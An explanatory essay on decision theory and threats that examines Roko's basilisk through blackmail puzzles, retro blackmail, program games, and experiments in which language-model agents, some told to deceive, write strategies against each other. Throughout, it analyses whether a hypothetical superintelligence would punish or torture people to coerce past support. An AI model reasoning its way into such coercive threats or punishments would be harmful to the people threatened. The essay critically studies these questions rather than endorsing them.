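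The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is "insane" to refuse at that point. In his example, you can pay a blackmailer $1 once to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin you. Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with the example of Fiona, who has received a blackmail letter. They say that when she supposes that she refuses, she should imagine a world in which agents who reason as she does refuse blackmail, so nobody would have sent her the letter. But Fiona already has the letter, and while her reasoning explains why people like her receive few of them, it doesn't help someone who receives one by mistake.

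Similarly, a threatener whose target has refused may have been right to think that "punish refusals" was the best policy, but it can now see that this is one of the cases where the policy fails.

### One commitment to cover everything

Forum writers who dislike calling a ruinous choice rational have suggested a way around this dispute. Nearly everyone accepts that it can be worth binding oneself before a predictor makes its prediction, but nobody can foresee every case in which this would help. An agent could instead make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The agent would then refuse the researcher's demand as a person keeps a resolution, without having to believe that refusing is the best thing to do at the time.

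This position is more modest than Gauthier's. A follower of Parfit could agree to it, since Parfit thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. An agent that made the commitment and kept it would be hard to distinguish by its behaviour from one that followed UDT.

It is less clear that an agent can bind itself merely by resolving to. Kavka would say that such a pledge is at most an attempt to form the intention. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before, but that is weak evidence about what they would do if keeping a resolution meant ruin or death, and even weaker evidence about what an artificial agent would do.

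The timing of the commitment matters more for Roko's argument. A commitment made today can affect predictions that others make from today onwards. People who propose the general commitment for human beings can ignore earlier predictions, because nobody has ever predicted human beings accurately enough for the difference to matter. Roko's machine cannot ignore them, because the only predictions that could have affected the donors' gifts were made before it existed. The wording of the commitment, "whatever it would have been good to have committed to", seems to cover those predictions too. But the machine would need a reason to adopt such a broad commitment when one limited to future predictions would bring it the same benefits from then on while requiring less of it.

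### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein ask which commitments a CDT agent would make if it could rewrite its own program, and show that the answer depends heavily on timing. Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the agent. Before it is copied, the agent has good reason to make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, CDT gives it no such reason, even though the two programs are identical and either both will make the change or neither will.

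A CDT agent would therefore turn itself into one that handles problems of this kind well if they begin after the change, and badly if they began before it. To show that this can be expensive, Soares and Fallenstein alter the story of the virus and call the new version *retro blackmail*. The virus would now cost the AI and the researcher $150 million each, and the demand is still $100 million. After the researcher obtains a copy of the AI's original source code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. The AI knows the situation, and the researcher knows that it can rewrite itself and must allow for this in his prediction.

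The researcher makes his prediction by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would adopt the change. According to CDT, the AI should treat that prediction as beyond its control. The AI then faces these outcomes, in millions of dollars.

| | The researcher predicts refusal and does nothing | The researcher predicts payment and releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes itself refuse | 0 | −150 |
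| The AI leaves itself as it is | 0 | −100 |

If the researcher predicts refusal, the change makes no difference. If he predicts payment, the change costs the AI a further $50 million. The change never helps, so the AI doesn't make it. The researcher foresees this, and the AI loses $100 million. An AI that was sure the researcher would predict payment would even give up $49 million to avoid the change. If it thought this only half likely, it would give up to $25 million.

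The opposing argument is that the researcher is studying the same reasoning that the AI is now going through. He will predict whichever decision it reaches, and will leave the AI alone if it decides to make the change and release the virus if it decides not to. The AI is therefore choosing between losing nothing and losing $100 million, so it should make the change, even though the researcher already has the code.

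Selecting policies is not enough to reach this conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein say that a version of CDT that chose the best policy would refuse in the original story but pay in retro blackmail, because it would still treat the researcher's prediction as independent of the AI's choice. The agent must also suppose that if its algorithm gave a different answer, every accurate prediction of that algorithm would have been different too. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual, and in 2015 they knew of no fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

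Roko's machine has the same timing problem as the AI in this story, although it would be making the threat rather than resisting one. Others had formed their expectations before it could bind itself. If it began by following CDT and rewrote itself on its first day, it might make itself carry out threats against people who had yet to choose, but it would see no benefit in also making itself punish people who had already chosen. To see a benefit in that, it would need to accept from the start that its reasoning determines what earlier people predicted about it. The researcher's prediction certainly depends on the AI's code, because he has that code, but nobody can be sure that the donors' guesses depend on the machine's code.

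### Does a bound agent decide anything?

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that committing oneself can be beneficial but denies that this supports a new theory of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves that box empty. You may then take both boxes or only the opaque one. Schwarz agrees that someone who learns of this before the prediction should bind herself to take only the opaque box if she can. But he says that binding turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of deciding, so her taking one box is no evidence that choosing one box is rational.

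If Schwarz is right, the value of binding oneself does not imply that an unbound agent should act as a bound one would. An unbound machine that has just learned who gave too little would still have to decide what to do.

Defenders of policy selection can reply that the agent can still deliberate each time, by asking what agents who do well in such situations are disposed to do and then doing that. Schwarz mentions several theories of this kind, including the functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares. He answers with a second puzzle, Newcomb's Revenge, which has the same two boxes but a different demon, who puts a million dollars in the opaque box if you would take *both* boxes in the original problem and leaves it empty if you would take one. Everyone now takes both boxes. Those who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take two leave with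 $1,001,000. The disposition that earns more in one puzzle therefore earns less in the other, and Schwarz sees no way to tell, without knowing more about the world, which puzzle we are more likely to meet.

A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz granted that this might be so if people cared only about money or pleasure. But in practice they also care about integrity, reputation and each other, which can give them ordinary reasons to cooperate.

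The reader's point is stronger for trustworthiness than for a readiness to punish. People reward those they expect to keep their word, but they often avoid or resist those they expect to hurt them. After predicting that the machine would punish donors, Roko wanted people to build something else. Suppose existing is worth 1,000 to the threatener in the running example. If its reputation as a punisher lowers its chance of coming into existence by two percentage points, the expected loss is 20, which cancels everything it hoped to gain. For such a threatener, the expectation of punishment works more like Newcomb's Revenge than like the original problem.

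### Which standpoint?

Anyone who accepts as-if commitment still has to say what the agent would have committed to, which depends on what the agent is supposed to have known. Soares and Fallenstein's stories have a natural starting point, just before the researcher makes his prediction. Roko's machine has no earlier self whose knowledge it could consult, so it has to imagine a standpoint nobody ever occupied and decide which of its present knowledge to leave out.

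In the running example, the answer can change with the standpoint even though the target, the refusal and the cost of punishing stay the same. Let *s* be the probability, from the chosen standpoint, that the target will comply if the threatener's policy is to punish refusals. As with an actual commitment, the policy is worth having if *s* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If the threatener forgets everything it has learned about the target, *s* may well be higher than that, in which case it should punish. If it remembers that this target belongs to a group of people who never give in, *s* is zero and it should not punish.

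Now suppose the agent judges from a standpoint so early that it does not know whether it will be the threatener or the target, and gives each an even chance. Under a rule that the threatener punishes refusals, the agent gets 5 on average (halfway between 20 and −10) if the target complies and −50.5 if the target refuses. The rule is now worth having only if *s* is above about 91 per cent. A standpoint earlier than the agent's own existence can therefore give it much less reason to punish than one just before the target's choice.

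One reply is that the agent should always use the earliest standpoint available and act as though it had committed itself before the universe began. This gives a definite rule and prevents the agent from choosing whichever standpoint suits it. But an agent that knows nothing about the world is poorly placed to choose policies for it, and if the agent is to keep some of its knowledge, somebody must say which parts. Early standpoints also encourage each side to settle its policy before it learns the other's, which is known as a commitment race.

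Another reply is that the difficulty lies in how the theory is formulated. On this view, we can already see what an agent should have committed to in the clear cases, and a better theory will one day cover the others. That is a reasonable hope for blackmail by someone who has read the agent's code, where most plausible standpoints favour refusing. In Roko's case the plausible standpoints disagree, and a donor would have to guess which one the machine will adopt before inferring anything about *p* from its decision theory.

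## When a prediction takes the place of a commitment

In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice can work through her copy of Bob's program to see whether it punishes people who leave him no money. If it does, she has as good a reason to pay as Schelling's house seller had to lower his price, even though Bob has announced nothing. She estimates *p*, the chance that she will be punished for refusing, entirely from the program.

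If Bob follows CDT and has the threatener's payoffs from the running example, the program does nothing when its input is that Alice left no money, because punishing would only lower his payoff by 1. Alice finds this out by running the program on that input, so *p* is zero and she keeps her money.

A Bob who selects policies may punish Alice for not paying, because he believes she has already read his decision in her copy of his program. But a Bob with no decision theory, whose program is the single line "if there is no money, punish", would make Alice pay just as surely. Neither Bob could bluff, because Alice would find any line that would make him spare her.

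### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study this situation through *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its formalisation to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

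Tennenholtz's best-known example, as Oesterheld (2018) describes it in *Robust program equilibrium*, is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only with exact copies of itself:

```
CopyChecker(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is identical to mine:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player submits a program to play the game. If both submit CopyChecker, which cooperates only with copies of itself, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else against CopyChecker, even a program that always cooperates, faces defection and gets at most 0. So neither player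 gains by switching, even though the game is played only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

Tennenholtz's result is more general than this example. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reports that Tennenholtz proved "loop-free" programs can support any individually rational play in a two-player game, which roughly means any play that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

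This description fits threats as well as cooperation. In the running example, suppose the threatener submits "punish if the target refuses" and the target submits "comply". This is an equilibrium, because the target would get −100 instead of −10 if it switched to refusing, and the threatener already has its best outcome. But "never punish" and "always refuse" are also an equilibrium, since the threatener gains nothing by punishing a program that refuses anyway.

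The players in these games sign no contract and leave no deposit with a third party. Unlike Schelling's threatener, they do not need to move in a fixed order. However, they cannot edit their programs after seeing what the other has submitted, so submitting a program is itself a commitment. Duclaux and colleagues describe the programs as "mutually transparent commitment devices". Tennenholtz's result therefore shows that a policy needs no further enforcement if a player has fixed it in advance and the other player can read it. It does not show that a policy nobody adopted can have the same effect.

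### Programs that never finish

CopyChecker defects against a program that differs from it only by a comment in the code. A more flexible program would try to predict what its opponent will do, but the opponent may be doing the same.

A forum discussion of blackmail shows how this can go wrong. In the scenario, a crime boss knows a mayor's secrets. The payoffs are those of the running example, with the boss as threatener and the mayor as target. The boss's program chooses whether to blackmail, and the mayor's program chooses whether to give in. One commenter went through several pairs of programs.

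| The boss's program | The mayor's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail only if the mayor would give in | Refuse if the boss runs exactly this program | No blackmail |
| Always blackmail | Refuse a boss who runs the program above, and otherwise give in | The boss gets 20 and the mayor −10 |
| Always blackmail | Always refuse | The boss gets −1 and the mayor −100 |
| Run the mayor's program to see if she gives in | Run the boss's program to see if he blackmails | Neither program halts |

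The last pair looks like this in simplified form:

```
Boss(mayor):
    run mayor(Boss)
    if it gives in, blackmail; otherwise do nothing

Mayor(boss):
    run boss(Mayor)
    if it blackmails, give in; otherwise refuse
```

The boss's program starts by running the mayor's, which starts by running the boss's, and so on forever. No run ever finishes, so neither program outputs a choice.

More computing power would not help, because two answers are equally consistent. If the boss blackmails and the mayor gives in, each has responded correctly to the other, and the same is true if he does nothing and she refuses. If somebody stops the chain at an arbitrary depth, the answer they fill in there determines whether there is any blackmail. If the innermost answer is that the mayor refuses, the boss one level up does nothing, the mayor above him refuses, and so on to the top. If the innermost answer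 is that she gives in, the boss blackmails and she gives in at every level.

The commenter expected two advanced agents to notice that endless simulation was wasteful and eventually make a choice, but did not know what they would choose.

### Acting without simulating

Oesterheld's repair is to let the program occasionally act without looking at its opponent. His version for the prisoner's dilemma has a small probability ε of cooperating straight away:

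```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run opponent(GroundedFairBot) and copy its action
```

When two copies of GroundedFairBot meet, each may simulate the other, but every program in the chain has the same chance, ε, of ending it. If ε is 1 per cent, the chain runs through 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, GroundedFairBot defects 99 per cent of the time, so the defector averages 0.03, when it would have got 2 by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply as long as ε is below two thirds. A program can't cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game, because it receives the same input in both.

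Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulation takes the place of the previous round. Programs of this kind are also less fragile than CopyChecker. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike, even if their code differs.

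They can take a long time to run, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions. A related program predicts its opponent's behaviour without running it, and cooperates with a probability slightly above the one it predicts. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that this program is not a best response to itself, because an opponent can cooperate with a probability slightly below 1 and still receive full cooperation.

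The same repair makes the boss's and mayor's programs halt but doesn't settle the dispute between them. Suppose the boss blackmails without simulating 1 per cent of the time, and the mayor refuses without simulating 1 per cent of the time. A chain of simulations is then about equally likely to end in a boss or a mayor. The boss blackmails about half the time, and the mayor, who runs a separate chain, gives in about half the time. In about a quarter of cases he blackmails her and she refuses, so on average she loses about 28 and he gains less than 5.

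The boss and the mayor would each do better with a program that never simulates, if only one of them switched. The boss would get nearly 20 on average by always blackmailing, and the mayor would lose only about 1 by always refusing. If both switched, the boss would get −1 and the mayor −100 every time. GroundedFairBot works well in the prisoner's dilemma because both players want the chain to end in cooperation, whereas the boss and the mayor want different endings.

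### Looking for a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues study a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

```
DupocBot(opponent):
    look for a proof, at most k symbols long,
        that opponent(DupocBot) cooperates
    if there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect
```

There are only finitely many proofs of a given length, so the search must end. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate.

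Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof about the other's proof, and so on. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain how a version of Löb's theorem avoids this regress. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself. Let *P* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If *P* had a short enough proof, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so it can also prove *P*. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates.

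Duclaux and colleagues also study the reverse program, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Neither program refers to payoffs, so the results also apply to the boss and the mayor if we read "cooperate" as "blackmail" for the boss and "give in" for the mayor. If the two players' limits on proof length are equal and large enough, the four pairings turn out as follows.

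| | The mayor refuses unless she proves that he blackmails | The mayor gives in unless she proves that he does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The boss does nothing unless he proves that she gives in** | He blackmails and she gives in | He does nothing |
| **The boss blackmails unless he proves that she refuses** | He blackmails and she refuses | He does nothing |

In the top left pairing, he blackmails only if he finds proof that it would work, and she gives in only if she finds proof that he means it. Each finds the proof, for the same reason that two DupocBots do, and she loses 10. In the bottom left pairing, neither finds a proof, so both fall back on their defaults and she loses 100. If she gives in by default, neither boss blackmails her. She cannot rely on this, because a boss who always blackmails would get his 20 from her.

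Even when each side has the other's complete program, predicting the outcome requires knowing what each program does when its search for a proof fails. The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with DupocBot only because its own proof search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that this search fails, within the same limit on proof length. Whether it can depends on an open problem in mathematical logic.

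### Experiments with language models

Until recently, there was little evidence about how players would fare with programs that logicians had not designed for the purpose. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored that code and played at random. Language models can now write and read such programs, although not perfectly.

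In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could predict a program's behaviour by reading its code. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify. Newer models would probably do better, but the task was also easier than a program game, because the opponent was fixed and did not read the other program's code.

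In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents played a game in ten stages. At each stage, they submitted programs that could read each other, and the programs played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ten times in a coin-collecting game on a grid.

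The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but mostly by studying the record between stages. Another model judged only 9.9 per cent of the later programs to be independent of what the opponent had done. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread, payoff maximisers took over in the coin game, while cooperative and deceptive agents could each form a stable population in the prisoner's dilemma. Because the agents relied on a record, these results are less informative about one-off threats, where the target has no record to study.

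Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program as the best response to the other's code, using the game's payoffs and tests of whether the code ran. They report that this solved several standard coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in these games have largely the same interests, unlike a threatener and its target.

Glass replaced code with plain English. Each of nine written strategies said when to split a sum of money equally with another player and when to keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 only interpreted the strategies. For each of the 81 ordered pairings, including those of a strategy with itself, it read both strategies and decided what the first required. Two other models decided the same cases and agreed with it in 79 and 78 of them. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it, had the highest score,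 59.06. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43.

Mirror has the same problem as the boss and the mayor. When it meets itself, its rule is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual taking. Claude, the referee, chose sharing, which Glass calls "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A less generous referee could have read the same document and chosen mutual taking.

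These experiments suggest that fallible readers can sometimes sustain conditional cooperation. They are weaker evidence about threats, because punishing generally doesn't leave the players worse off. A player who responds to defection by defecting gains from it within the round, and one who withholds money from a selfish opponent ends up with more. The threatener in the running example loses 1 by punishing, and none of these experiments tested whether a model would expect another agent to accept such a loss after the target had refused.

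### What a human can predict about a superintelligence

A prediction can replace a commitment only if the target has the threatener's program, or a reliable model of it, and the threatener later runs that same program. If the threatener is also reasoning about the target, the target needs a way to keep its reasoning from going on forever.

Roko's donors cannot simulate the machine or search for proofs about its code, because nobody has written the program yet. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. The machine may one day have an excellent model of the donors, but that makes little difference, because what they give depends on their own model of the machine, which its later understanding of them cannot improve.

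Partial knowledge may still be useful. To examine how much players need to know about each other, Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a belief about the opponent, such as an even chance that it is one of two programs. In calculations with a fixed set of eight programs, equilibria could generally sustain more cooperation when the programs learned more about each other.

They also prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are those of the original game, as if neither program could read anything. In the running example, if both sides had to choose without seeing anything of the other, the threatener would not punish and the target would refuse. Duclaux and colleagues mention testing as a practical case, because a player who sees only how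 a program behaves on a set of test inputs learns nothing about what it will do on others.

Roko's case meets only half of this condition, because the machine might find out exactly what donors gave, but donors cannot observe the machine. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a donor already convinced of the punishment will pay. But that conviction would have to come from an argument such as Roko's.

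People do eventually stop reasoning, because they get tired or lose interest. A donor might reason that the machine will punish her only if the threat would have worked on her, that the threat works only if she gives in, and that she should give in only if the machine will punish her. If she starts by assuming she will be frightened into paying, each step confirms that the threat is real, but if she starts by assuming she will refuse, each step confirms that it is empty. When she stops, she has learned what her own assumption implies but very little about the machine.

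Donors might be able to predict a superintelligence's policy on punishment without seeing its code, if every sufficiently rational agent would reach the same conclusion. Similarly, someone can predict that a calculator will give 56 for seven times eight without seeing its circuits, because every working calculator gives the same answer. But decision theorists disagree about what a superintelligence should do, so a donor who relies on this argument needs to know which theory it will follow and what it will believe about people like her.

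## Whether a superintelligence would carry out the threat afterwards

To predict whether Roko's machine would punish her, a donor has to consider the choice the machine would face after people have given or kept their money. By then, punishing would lower the threatener's payoff by 1 in the running example and gain it nothing. A threatener that follows CDT therefore leaves the target alone, unless punishing this target will change someone else's behavior.

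### When later targets are watching

Reinhard Selten studied that exception in 1978 in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain has shops in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If she stays out, she gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If she enters, the chain can share the market, which gives both of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. The chain loses 2 by fighting instead of sharing, but gains 3 for each later competitor it scares off, so fighting an early entrant seems worthwhile.

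In the twentieth town, however, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The nineteenth competitor can work this out. She knows a price war against her would not keep the twentieth out, so the chain has no reason to fight her either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would fight the early entrants anyway.

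Game theorists later found that fighting makes sense if the competitors are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general version of this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows what happened in earlier rounds. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is the kind that always carries out its threat. If the player is patient enough, it can imitate that kind and get almost as much as it would from a binding commitment.

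Suppose the threatener in the running example meets 100 targets in turn, and the first target thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that it always punishes refusals. A target refuses only if it thinks the chance of punishment is one in ten or less. If the threatener then punishes it, the remaining targets have seen something they had thought at most 10 per cent likely, but which was certain if the threatener always punishes. By Bayes' rule, their credence that it always punishes rises at least tenfold. Three such rises take that credence from one in 1,000 to certainty, so a threatener that always punishes meets at most three refusals and ends with at least 97 × 20 − 3 = 1,937.

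Those punishments benefit the punisher only by influencing targets who see them and have yet to choose. Roko's donors all chose before the machine existed, so none could have seen how it treated anyone else. The machine might have other dealings, perhaps with rival machines, in which it wants its threats taken seriously. If one rival remained and its compliance was worth 20, punishing a donor would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of the rival giving in by more than five percentage points. Punishing people for what they failed to do before the machine was built is unlikely to have that large an effect. The rival would learn more from seeing how the machine treats someone who defies it directly.

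### A bluff costs less

In his 2014 explanation, Yudkowsky first raised the objection to Roko that the machine gains nothing by punishing a past refusal, but he did not think this settled the matter. Many people, including him, reject the argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he said that most of their reasons also count against this objection.

Yudkowsky's next objection applies to other decision theories too. If a threatener can influence a target through the target's expectations, it would most like the target to expect punishment, and then to avoid spending resources on punishing. Yudkowsky compared a blackmailer who punishes nobody to a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player does best if the other player cooperates because he believes she will cooperate if and only if he does, and she then defects.

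The target needs to know the threatener very well to rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky thought two AI agents might know each other well enough to cooperate with confidence, if both badly wanted to. A human target, however, has no motive to acquire this knowledge even if she could, because the better she can tell a real threat from a bluff, the more reason the threatener has to make the threat real. Yudkowsky added that there were other obstacles, but he would not describe them in case his argument had a flaw that somebody could exploit, so nobody else can assess them.

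### When following through pays

Yudkowsky did not put numbers on this objection, but the payoffs of the running example make it possible to do so. Let *a*₁ be the chance that the target complies if the threatener really would follow through, and *a*₀ the chance that it complies if the threatener would not. Judged before the target chooses, following through is worth 20*a*₁ − (1 − *a*₁), because the threatener gets 20 from a target that complies and loses 1 on a target that refuses. Bluffing is worth 20*a*₀. Following through therefore pays only if

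20 × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) > 1 × (1 − *a*₁).

The left side is what the threatener gains from the extra compliance, and the right side is what it expects to spend on punishment. Here are the results for three targets.

| Target | *a*₁ | *a*₀ | Value of following through | Value of bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely complies, whatever the threatener's policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Complies slightly more often if the threat is real | 0.30 | 0.25 | 5.30 | 5.00 |
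| Nearly always complies, whatever the policy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 17.90 | 18.00 |

The third target is by far the most frightened, but the threatener does best to bluff against this target, who would comply just as often with a bluffer. Following through benefits the threatener only against the second target. The deciding factor is *tracking*, the degree to which the target's compliance depends on whether the threatener really would follow through.

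Once the target has acted, a threatener that follows CDT ignores this condition because it can no longer change either chance. A threatener that selects policies still considers the condition, so it can refuse to punish for a reason unrelated to CDT. Roko's post did not depend on what the machine would do, so if the post frightened some readers into giving money, it raised *a*₁ and *a*₀ equally.

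### How accurate the target must be

A threat may be worth carrying out even if humans predict superintelligences only slightly better than a coin toss would. Suppose the target's prediction is right with probability *r*, whether or not the threatener would punish, and the target complies exactly when it predicts punishment. Then *a*₁ is *r* and *a*₀ is 1 − *r*, and following through is worthwhile when *r* is above 21/41, or about 0.512.

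The prediction has to be this accurate both about threateners that punish and about those that don't. Someone who always predicts punishment is right every time about a machine that punishes, but only because she predicts the same thing whatever the machine's policy is.

The larger difficulty is that a sensible target would not act on such a weak prediction. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1 per cent that the threatener would follow through, and its predictions are right 60 per cent of the time. If it predicts punishment, its credence rises to only about 1.5 per cent. It then expects to lose 1.5 by refusing and 10 by complying, so it refuses. Its credence passes the 10 per cent threshold for complying only if its predictions are right more than 11 times in 12. If they are less accurate, it refuses regardless of what it predicts, so *a*₁ and *a*₀ are both zero and the threatener has no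 reason to follow through.

The threatener also has no reason to follow through if the target starts out very fearful. Suppose the target's starting credence in punishment is 50 per cent and its predictions are again 60 per cent accurate. Even when it predicts that the threatener will not punish, it still sees a 40 per cent chance of punishment, so it complies whatever it predicts, and a bluffer would get the same 20. The prediction affects whether the target complies only if its starting credence is neither too low nor too high.

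| Accuracy of the prediction | Starting credences at which the target acts on it |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% to 14% |
| 80% | 3% to 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% to 68% |
| 99% | 0.1% to 92% |

A donor's starting credence that the threat will be carried out should depend on how the threatener chooses, and a policy-selecting threatener chooses based on how the target will respond. We therefore can't simply assume that donors start at 1 per cent and conclude that they can ignore the threat unless they are excellent predictors. Suppose a target starts at 1 per cent, predicts correctly 95 per cent of the time and acts on its prediction. Following through is then worth 18.95 to the threatener and bluffing only 1, so a policy-selecting threatener that knew this would follow through. The target's 1 per cent would then be too low, unless it had a separate reason to doubt that the threatener selects policies.

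If the target corrects this by starting with a credence of 99 per cent, it complies no matter what it predicts. The threatener then loses nothing by bluffing, so 99 per cent is hard to justify as well. Starting at zero is more stable. The target treats any prediction of punishment as a mistake and refuses, so the threatener has no reason to punish, which makes the target's belief correct. As in Bagwell's game with noisy signals, more than one set of beliefs can be consistent with the payoffs.

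In a LessWrong discussion, two users gave very different estimates of how much responding to Roko's machine or ignoring it would change the chance of something significant happening. One, who was worried, thought the change was almost certainly more than one in 1,000. The other's best guess was one in ten billion, give or take two orders of magnitude, partly because the machine would need enough information about a person to recreate her and would have to find that worthwhile. Neither user had data, and they disagreed about much more than the threatener's decision theory.

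### Cheap punishments and rare ones

A superintelligence with enormous resources might need only a negligible share of them to punish. Suppose the cost of punishing in the running example is *c* instead of 1, and that 5 per cent of donors give if the machine would not punish and 5.5 per cent give if it would, so only one donor in 200 is tracking its policy. Following through is not worthwhile at a cost of 1, but it is when *c* is below about 0.1. The objection that punishing wastes resources is therefore weaker than it sounds if there is any tracking at all.

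But with no tracking, punishing isn't worthwhile if it uses any resources at all. When punishment uses almost none, small effects in the other direction also become decisive. If the prospect of punishment put off slightly more donors than it attracted, as it put off Roko, the machine would be better off not punishing even if doing so used no resources.

Carrying out the threat could also provoke another superintelligence. One forum writer who takes the threat seriously suggests that a machine that tortured people might one day meet another that is friendly to evolved life and hostile to torturers. If the first machine stood to lose even a millionth of its resources this way, torture would have to improve its prospects by at least as much to be worthwhile. The writer thinks a millionth is probably a vast overestimate, since unfriendly machines might outnumber friendly ones or never come within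 their reach, but nobody has a good way to estimate the figure.

The same writer suggests that the machine could save effort by punishing only in possible worlds with some rare, random feature. This might work. In the running example, a threatener that punishes a random 11 per cent of refusals loses an average of 0.11 per refusal instead of 1. A target certain of the policy expects to lose 11 by refusing, so it still does better to comply.

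But a target that is uncertain about the threatener's policy now needs much more convincing. When the threatener punished every refusal, a credence of 10 per cent was enough to make the target comply. If the threatener punishes 11 per cent of refusals, the target should comply only if it is more than 91 per cent sure of the policy. The threatener could compensate by increasing the harm from 100 to 1,000, if doing so took no more resources. Even then, the target would have to distinguish a threatener that rarely punishes from one that never does, which is harder than distinguishing one that always punishes from one that never does.

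### Whether a crude model is enough

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that a target does not need to understand most of a superintelligence's mind. The superintelligence's decision whether to punish might depend on one short argument, which the worried forum writer thinks humans can follow as well as a machine can. Yudkowsky has suggested that it can be rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an agent as alien as a machine that cares only about making paperclips. If so, a detailed model of the other agent is not always necessary.

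The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma overlooks that a threatener benefits if its target cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, whereas both players in the dilemma benefit if each can tell that the other will cooperate. The threatener can follow a donor's reasoning to the conclusion that it should punish her, and then ask whether she could have detected a decision not to punish.

The writer answers that, on some decision theories, the shared argument determines both what the donor believes and what the machine does. If the machine can reject the conclusion, the donor was wrong to draw it. That may be true, but a donor who is wrong still gives the same amount of money. The machine gains by following through only if the donor would have noticed a flaw in the argument and kept her money had the argument been flawed.

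Another forum user set a much higher standard for a real target. The donor would need to have done something like mathematics on the machine's decision, including how her understanding of the machine affects its understanding of her. On this view, the machine would know that people who have merely worried about it have not done this. The user recalled someone asking whether a superintelligence could really get the chance that punishing such a person was worthwhile below one in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, reportedly answered, "Flatly: yes." He gave no calculation with the answer, and nothing in the public arguments justifies that much confidence. But the machine would at least be better able than the donor to judge how well she had predicted it.

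A machine that can tell which people were tracking its policy would also have no reason to have a policy of punishing most of those who refused, because the threat would have had no effect on them. Anyone who tracked the policy perfectly would have complied if the machine would punish her for refusing. The machine would have a reason to punish only those who tracked its policy fairly well but made a mistake.

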